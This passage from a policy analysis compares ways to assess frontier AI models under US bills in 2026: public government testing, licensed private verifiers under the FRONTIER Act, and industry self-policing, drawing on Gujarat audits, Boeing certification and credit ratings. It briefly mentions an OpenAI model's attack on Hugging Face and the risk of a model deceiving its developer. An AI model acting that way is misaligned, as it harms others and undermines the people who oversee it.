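By September 2026 Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to LaCasse, the talks were largely a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators considered letting the secretary of commerce require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent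 harm. That power would go well beyond the voluntary office Cruz had resisted two years earlier.

His new position may not mean he now supports a larger center. The secretary of commerce would need someone to judge the quality of a company's proof, and the center's staff would be the obvious people to ask. But the secretary could also rely on private auditors, or accept the company's documents without much checking. Congress could impose a duty on developers without funding the center, but the department would then have a power it could hardly use.

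The talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he still wanted a bill but had no bipartisan agreement. He said he was "frustrated" that the committee therefore could not take one up until the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress. In October, Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, released her own framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

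Other members want to go further than voluntary testing. Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the May letter about Mythos, wants federal law to require a "kill switch", a way to shut an AI system down. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A better-funded testing office would not achieve either goal, although someone in government would still have to determine which systems a ban covered.

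Agreement in Congress is therefore broad but fairly shallow. Members of both parties accept that the federal government should have some experts who test AI models and examine Chinese systems and threats such as hacking and biological weapons. They have not agreed on how many experts to hire, which other agencies should share the work, or what should happen when a model fails a test. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted in September that President Trump's opposition to regulation makes the last question especially hard to settle.

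### Where the bill stood in December 2026

As of early December, the committee's June vote was the last known formal action on H.R. 9363. The bill had no known counterpart in the Senate or in the annual defense authorization bill. The defense bill would be a natural route, because Congress passes one every year and often attaches other measures to it. The fiscal year 2021 defense bill included the AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend.

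In November, Whitesides launched a congressional caucus on AI safety and innovation with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) from Whitesides's office. All three had signed the May letter. Lawmakers were already discussing their AI plans for the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. If H.R. 9363 doesn't become law before then, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it and win another committee vote.

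## How would licensed private verifiers work, and who prefers them to a larger public center?

Two weeks before Representative Jay Obernolte introduced his bill to put the center into law, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger plan in which private firms would assess the biggest AI developers. The government would license these firms, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI models or developers against standards it sets or approves. Most prominent supporters of IVOs also want a bigger public center. They disagree with supporters of government testing mainly about who should carry out legally required assessments.

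### Three ways to divide the work

| | Government testing | Licensed verifiers | Industry policing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | A federal office | Congress sets a broad goal, and a federal office approves each verifier's methods | The companies, separately or together |
| Who tests | Government staff, with some contractors | A private firm, usually one the developer picks | The companies, and any outsiders they invite |
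| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The developer | The developer, or charitable donors |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody at the center today, though a law could change that | A court or the secretary of commerce, in limited cases | The company |

The last row is less clear-cut in practice. Days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, the federal government ordered the company to cut off access, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the danger and complained that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, describes a standing government veto over releases as the status quo. So the administration can favor self-policing and still intervene when it wants to, but companies have no published standard to try to meet.

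### What the Great American AI Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, to collect comments before introducing it formally. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and hire a licensed IVO. The center would issue the licenses and could revoke one if a verifier lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. Verifiers would send their audits to the center, and state attorneys general could also request them.

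The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 through 2029 and let it charge fees to verifiers and large developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) compares this with a current appropriation of $15 million. That figure probably includes part of the center's loan. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supports the draft, said he was already working to get the center more money for fiscal year 2027, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

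Descriptions of the verifiers' job differ. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they would audit companies' compliance with the draft's transparency requirements. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the IVO model, called their job "an independent crash test of the products themselves" in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026).

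According to the sponsors' summary, verifiers would check that a developer follows its own framework and assess whether the framework is good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". If a company promised to test each new model for biological risk with ten multiple-choice questions, it would pass the first check by asking them, but should fail the second because ten questions can't show much. Cybersecurity Dive's description leaves out the second job, which is harder. Hadfield's crash test comparison somewhat overstates that job, since the verifier would be judging a company's plans and procedures. A good verifier would presumably test models to do that, but the summary doesn't require a pass or fail for each product.

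Hadfield also wrote that if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Under the provisions described in the summary, attorneys general could seek injunctions when a developer violates the transparency section, for example by failing to follow its own framework, and verifiers could refer violations of the verification section. But the summary doesn't list a bad safety finding as a violation in itself. A court could probably stop a release that broke the company's own published rules, but if those rules were weak, a dangerous release might not break them.

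### How the July bill would handle a bad finding

In July the sponsors took the parts about frontier developers out of the draft and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The larger draft had drawn opposition over its plan to override state laws on developing AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that plan, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the new bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written," called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

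The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), moves licensing from the center to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also settles several questions that the summary of the June draft leaves open.

To get a license, a firm would submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and a way to keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, but each verifier would propose its own tests.

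Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would need an IVO. The developer would choose and hire its verifier and have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The assessment would also cover models the company uses only internally. This would improve on current practice, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

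The verifier would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not read a bad report first and decide whether to pass it on. By contrast, the center's 2025 agreement with Scale AI let developers keep their results from the government.

Suppose a verifier reports on 1 March that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak. The developer can keep selling the model throughout the process, but it must tell the verifier by 15 March what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the government a report that includes the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original assessment.

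The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when a developer must take corrective action, but it doesn't itself require the developer to adopt the verifier's recommendations. A developer that refused to hire a verifier, withheld access or skipped its report could owe up to $1 million a day. Depending on the Under Secretary's rules, a developer that met those requirements but left the weakness in place might owe nothing.

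The secretary of commerce would have a stronger power over models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on such grounds only through these orders, so the bill would limit improvised interventions like the one against Fable 5.

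The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A secretary who wanted to act could argue that many serious weaknesses create a present risk, but one who didn't could wait for stronger evidence, since nothing in the verifier's report would force a decision.

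The system would also take time to start. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no firm qualified. If the President signed the bill on 1 January 2027, and the Under Secretary took six months to write the rules and another six to license a firm, developers could wait until the end of 2028 to hire one.

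King, who wants Congress to pass the bill, points out two gaps in its coverage. First, a company that had spent far more than $10 billion could still escape the IVO requirement if it didn't yet have much revenue. Second, the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the Under Secretary may raise but not lower. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing, so the most dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Both gaps look easy to fix, and the second seems serious enough that Congress should fix it before passing the bill.

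### Hadfield's case for a market

Hadfield rejected the alternative of giving the center enough money to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". Researchers can attack a model and learn a lot about it, she argued, but they can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. They have to invent that science quickly and then rebuild it as models improve. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. If the law guaranteed verifiers customers and access, investors would fund the field and talented people would join it.

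In April 2023, before the bill, Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. As King describes it, the government would set objectives and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the IVO model in nearly the same terms, with the government setting standards for outcomes and licensed experts competing to verify them. Fathom, a nonprofit that Hadfield works with, is the model's main advocate. It reports that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier labs. Clark's employer, Anthropic, would be one of the first companies that verifiers assessed.

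Her premise is widely shared. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that it is still very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. But the lack of reliable tests is also a problem for licensing. The Under Secretary would have to find a firm's plan "adequate to ensure" acceptable safety before anyone had established which methods do that. Officials would either reject most applicants or approve plans without evidence that they would work, and after a year or two without a licensed verifier, they would be under a lot of pressure to approve.

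The argument about money is stronger. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers. If each paid its verifier $17 million a year, the total would be about the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks an equipped public center needs. For a company that barely met the bill's spending threshold, that payment would be about 0.5% of its AI development budget. Legally requiring companies to pay verifiers could therefore easily raise more for testing than appropriators have been willing to provide.

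But the government could raise money from industry without using private testers. The June draft would let the center charge fees to large developers, and the center could spend them on its own scientists. A market's advantages over a fee-funded public office are higher pay, faster hiring and several groups trying different methods. Pay and hiring speed matter a great deal because the center has trouble recruiting. A variety of methods is less certain, since five customers might support only two or three verifiers.

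Trahan's office similarly argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They could certainly hire faster, but they might be slower to change their methods than her office expects, because a license would depend on a plan that officials had approved.

A verifier would also have to make judgments that go beyond science. The July bill treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who thinks a model will speed up cancer research but might also help a terrorist would have to weigh one against the other, and expertise in biology or computing gives no special authority to do that. This comes close to the value judgments that federal rules reserve for government employees. Hadfield described the June draft as having the center define acceptable risk, working with the White House science office,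 security agencies and outside experts, which seems better.

### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

King expects competition to improve verifiers, because no developer would want one that charged more or had a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is a good reason to expect verifiers to be fast and cheap, but not to expect them to be strict. A developer gains from a strict verifier only if the developer's customers, insurers or regulators can tell it from a lax one.

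Verifiers have a reason to be lenient when the companies they assess pay them. Suppose a verifier has three clients that each pay $15 million a year. If a harsh report drives one away, the verifier loses $15 million. If officials catch it being lenient and revoke its license, it loses all $45 million. Leniency is still more profitable unless the chance of losing the license for it is more than a third of the chance of losing the client over a harsh report. The penalty is severe, but it deters leniency only if someone in government can recognize a bad assessment.

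The July bill provides some protection. Officials must revoke a firm's license if models it verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the firm had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The bill also requires rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing a verifier's sources of funding. For the simpler compliance audits that all large developers would need, it forbids paying auditors according to the result and bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The section on IVOs has no such bans, so the Under Secretary would have to add them by regulation.

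The bill would also remove a possible deterrent by making licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A small firm couldn't insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, so without immunity perhaps nobody would apply for a license. But with immunity, a careless verifier could lose little besides its license.

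Another approach is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors could not win business by being lenient, because developers would have no say in who audited them next and could not dismiss an auditor after a bad report.

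The plan's weak point is that its fees are optional. The developers with the most to hide have the least reason to opt in, and the clearinghouse would have to keep the others happy enough to continue paying. Assigning auditors would work better if the law required both the audit and the fee. Neutral assignment wouldn't change much if there were only two or three qualified auditors, since every developer would soon have dealt with all of them.

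Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) combines the methods. Developers would choose an accredited verifier for routine checks, but the government would also examine developers, assign some audits itself and order extra ones when it had cause for concern. A verifier that was lenient with a client would risk the next auditor finding what it had missed. This looks like the most practical proposal for private verification, although it needs a government office that can run its own examinations.

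Even an honest verifier can check for the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which accompanies the group's eight conditions for effective assessment, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The FRONTIER Act is also narrow, covering only catastrophes, though it would leave states free to regulate how people use AI, including in hiring. The public could mistake a verifier's approval for a sign that a model is safe in general.

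### A small pool of experts, and the dispute over METR

Licensing would depend on having qualified firms, but Khan writes that a pool of outside firms able to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today." Existing groups are mostly small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

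Evaluators can also have non-financial ties to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the top AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, as people had to RAND's in 2023.

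METR says it takes no money from frontier labs, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

Most professions would want disclosure of a close family tie to a board member of the company under investigation. The timing doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest, since people usually discuss a board seat before taking it. But Curi reports no evidence that METR's findings were biased. The complaint about hiring is weaker, because almost everyone who understands frontier models has worked at a company that builds them. If the Under Secretary read "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" strictly, the best-qualified evaluators might not get a license.

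Large contractors could fill some of the gap. Booz Allen, which does a lot of defense work, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations look only at performance and ignore problems such as how often a model writes insecure software. Firms like this have fewer personal ties to the labs, but they have their own commercial interests and may have less experience with the strangest risks, such as a model deceiving its developer.

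A public center would have the same problem. Khan notes that it would also have to hire people from the frontier labs, and would need rules on recusal and on how soon staff could return to the labs. The government has more experience writing and enforcing such rules than a new industry would, which counts in favor of a public center.

### Who would check the verifiers?

Under the June draft, the center would have licensed verifiers and received up to $100 million a year for that and its other work. The July bill would have the Under Secretary supervise verifiers instead, and according to a summary from Trahan's office, none of its nine sections authorizes a budget for this. Developers would pay a fee, but only to cover the cost of a register.

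Each year, five very large developers would produce at least ten assessments and about 20 quarterly summaries of risks from internal models, along with incident reports and arguments over redactions. A few good people could read all of this, but checking whether the assessments were right would take many more.

The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but a licensed verifier would carry it out. Officials could see the full report and supporting materials on request, but would have no general right to test the model themselves. If two verifiers disagreed, an office without its own experts would have little basis for choosing between them. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the verifiers' independence and capacity, which would help officials see general trends but not resolve a disputed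 test.

King recommends that Congress "invest heavily" in the center and let it supply trusted methods to government and industry, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. This is sensible, but it means the government would still have to pay for a capable center even if private firms did the verification. Private verification could reduce that cost, because repeating a sample of tests requires fewer people than running all of them, though the people have to be just as good.

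### The case for government testers

If the government needs expert testers anyway, it could have them do the assessments. Khan argues that it should consider this, in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that goes through each provision of a federal framework OpenAI published in June 2026.

OpenAI proposed that the center evaluate the most capable models before release, and that developers also hire private assessors certified by the center. Khan compares the second part with FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud computing services, which uses private assessors because there are too many products for the government to check itself. There are about five frontier developers, so AI doesn't present that problem. Government staff could probably start sooner than private assessors, whose industry doesn't exist yet. They also wouldn't depend on the companies for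 income, and they could work with classified intelligence about weapons and hacking. Khan accepts that using both government and private assessors may make sense if the number of models grows.

This argument is stronger on the number of companies than on the amount of work. Each developer releases several models a year and changes them afterward, and the most worrying models may be in use inside the company before anyone outside hears of them. Monitoring even five companies continuously would take a much larger staff than the center can now afford.

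Under OpenAI's framework, a government test could become a formality. The center could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. A heavy workload would therefore weaken the requirement, and Congress could weaken it without a vote to do so by keeping the center's budget flat. Khan suggests a limited extension when the center misses a deadline, instead of automatic permission. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its test.

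Another weakness of government testing is that the testers work for politicians. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have put new limits on the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and sees this as a reason for Congress to build up private auditors under federal oversight. Private auditors would be somewhat better protected from political pressure, but an administration that controlled their licenses would still have considerable influence over them.

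### Self-policing, and the demand for binding rules

By September 2026, the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself on top of a voluntary federal framework, and it wanted neither compulsory system. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. A White House official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and understood what the framework required, adding, "These people are not 12-year-olds." The official said the companies were free to "throttle their models" if they thought the situation was so dire, but that they first needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted.

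The official was right that the companies know the most about their models. But they hadn't agreed on anything, in large part because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage. Outside rules are useful because of this problem, and waiting for a consensus means relying on the companies to solve it themselves.

Self-policing had produced some results. OpenAI identified six new safety incidents that month and published a system for reporting such incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex ones. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, but fierce competition makes that unlikely. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, approved of the companies' efforts but told Curi that they were "only based on their goodwill".

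On 16 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They also wanted mandatory, independent audits, and they wanted Congress to let states add stricter rules. They didn't specify whether public employees or private firms should do the auditing, so supporters of either system could sign. The letter is evidence of broad opposition to self-policing, but not of a preference for IVOs or for a larger center.

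Senators were considering similar ideas. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators wanted the bill to override state AI laws and give the government power to block unsafe models. Maria Cantwell's October framework would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September.

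States may introduce private auditing before the federal government does. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a new Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. A bill in the New York State Legislature would limit developers to state-accredited verifiers from 2029. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations of this kind. Khan warned that OpenAI's plan could remove state laws before the federal replacement worked. The same could happen under the FRONTIER Act if its ban took effect before the Under Secretary had licensed any verifiers.

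## What happened when other regulators relied on private inspectors?

Licensed AI verifiers don't exist yet, so nobody knows how they would behave, but governments have relied on private inspectors in other industries for decades, with mixed results. Inspectors have often been too lenient when the company they inspected also chose and paid them. They were much more honest in an Indian experiment that changed those arrangements. In American drug review, companies cover much of the cost but government employees make the decisions, which shows that a government can take an industry's money without letting companies choose who reviews their products.

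| | Who inspects | Who picks the inspector | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, old system | Private auditors | The plant | The plant |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, experiment | Private auditors | A random draw | A central fund |
| Aircraft certification | Mostly the manufacturer's employees, under government supervision | Mostly the manufacturer | Mostly the manufacturer |
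| Credit ratings | Private agencies | The borrower | The borrower |
| Drug review | Government scientists | The government | Companies and taxpayers |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced private environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. An auditor could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose certification for filing a false report. A plant that sent no report risked losing its water and electricity.

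The prices suggested that something was wrong. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions during 2009 and 2010. About half the plants kept the old system, and the others got a package of changes:

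- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

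The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors had reported 7 percent of them above the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would look acceptable without being suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent of readings.

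Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. An AI licensing office could likewise choose excellent verifiers and still get poor reports if the incentives were wrong.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could simply pocket the higher fee. There is weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped when the bonus began. But the bonus began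 at the same time for every plant in that group, so something else could have caused the jump.

More honest reports also led to less pollution. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on the usual spread of readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the researchers could not distinguish the small fall in air pollution from chance.

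The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the board's penalties gave a plant slightly above the limit little to fear from an honest auditor. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent above the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than one case in ten. For plants more than ten times above the limit, it did so in more than seven cases in ten.

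The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. In 2012, the board approved changes based on the research, and it applied them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so officials can't steer a friendly auditor to a particular plant. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people who repeat the readings could eventually collude with auditors.

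Gujarat's auditors measured known substances against legal limits, and the colleges used the same methods at the same outlets. AI evaluators have no comparable limits, so two teams might agree that a model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks and still disagree about whether it was dangerous. In one respect, though, AI measurements are easier to repeat. A developer can save a model and let a second team test exactly the same version, while smoke changes from week to week.

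### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' own employees do some of the checking. These employees, called designees, stay on the company's payroll but act for the government when they decide whether a part or system meets the rules. Other countries do this too, since a regulator would struggle to employ enough specialists in every part of a modern aircraft.

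Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. That year it changed to the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, under which it authorizes a company instead. An experienced company can then choose and manage the designees with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 designees.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software, called MCAS, that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, resulted from an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. The FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and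 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. It initially kept the safety documents that covered MCAS but later delegated them too. An international review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 designees. Only six of the engineers were senior. The rule about what to delegate was sensible, but the office had too few experienced people to follow it.

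In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the designees surveyed said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some designees raised concerns about the MAX inside the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Boeing's managers and advisers handled much of the communication between designees and the agency, which saved FAA engineers time but made it harder for them to learn what worried the people closest to the design.

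The Transportation Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reached similar conclusions in a 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's designees were not independent enough under the ODA structure.

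Replacing the designees with government employees would not have solved every problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in ways that helped Boeing, for example on protecting the 787 from lightning. American airlines also had an excellent safety record under delegation, with just one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Delegation seems to work reasonably well for familiar technology and much worse for a new system that few people outside the company understand.

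Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects as a designee. Before delegating findings on critical design features, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also allows larger fines for companies that put undue pressure on designees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Earlier fines had been small for a company of Boeing's size. In 2015, Boeing paid $12 million to settle a group of enforcement cases, after earning more than $80 billion in gross profits during the period when most of the violations occurred.

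The FAA also took back some work. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, and that September it let Boeing issue some certificates for both models again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) announced on 17 July 2026 that it had found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and three days later it let Boeing issue all the certificates again.

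Alternating weeks was a good way to test the arrangement, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results. Boeing may perform differently once the FAA watches less closely. The certificates also cover individual finished aircraft, not the design, as Airways' *FAA Restores Boeing Authority* points out. Issuing them is therefore a fairly routine task, and the FAA's decision to return it to Boeing is only weak evidence that the company's employees could now judge another system like MCAS.

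In late 2025 the FAA also expanded the ODA program to include some certification of airmen, such as pilots, according to NBAA (2025), a business aviation group. Two of the 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 audit are still listed as open. One is to update the FAA's rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft models, which was one of the main weaknesses the MAX exposed.

AI verifiers would work for outside firms, not for the developer, so the comparison is imperfect. They would probably be more willing to report bad news than an engineer whose employer wants the aircraft finished. But the shortage of government experts is a problem in either case. In 2017, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned that checks after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features in a design. A regulator can repeat a pollution reading with a sample and a laboratory,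 but finding a flaw in flight-control software requires someone who understands how the whole system works, and advanced AI is at least as hard to understand.

### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The company or bank that issues a bond usually chooses the rating agency and pays for the rating. Investors use ratings to compare bonds, and financial rules have often let institutions hold less capital against highly rated ones. A good rating can therefore bring a regulatory benefit, as a verifier's approval might under a licensing system.

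Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many complicated securities built from mortgages and other loans. Large numbers of these securities defaulted in 2007 and 2008. The defaults alone don't prove that the agencies favored their clients, because many people with no clients to please also misjudged the housing market.

Comparisons between raters provide better evidence, and Duflo and colleagues summarize two. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing securities was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

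The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the issuer-pays system gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even in the troubled mortgage markets, higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. But ratings can be in the right order and still all be too high. If a security rated as nearly risk-free has a 10 percent chance of default, knowing that the next grade down has a 30 percent chance doesn't help the buyer much. An AI verifier could likewise rank five models correctly and approve all five when two should fail.

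Investors could partly protect themselves when they had a second rating to compare. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded higher interest when an issuer-paid rating was more favorable than an investor-paid one. Someone reading the only independent assessment of an AI model would have nothing to compare it with.

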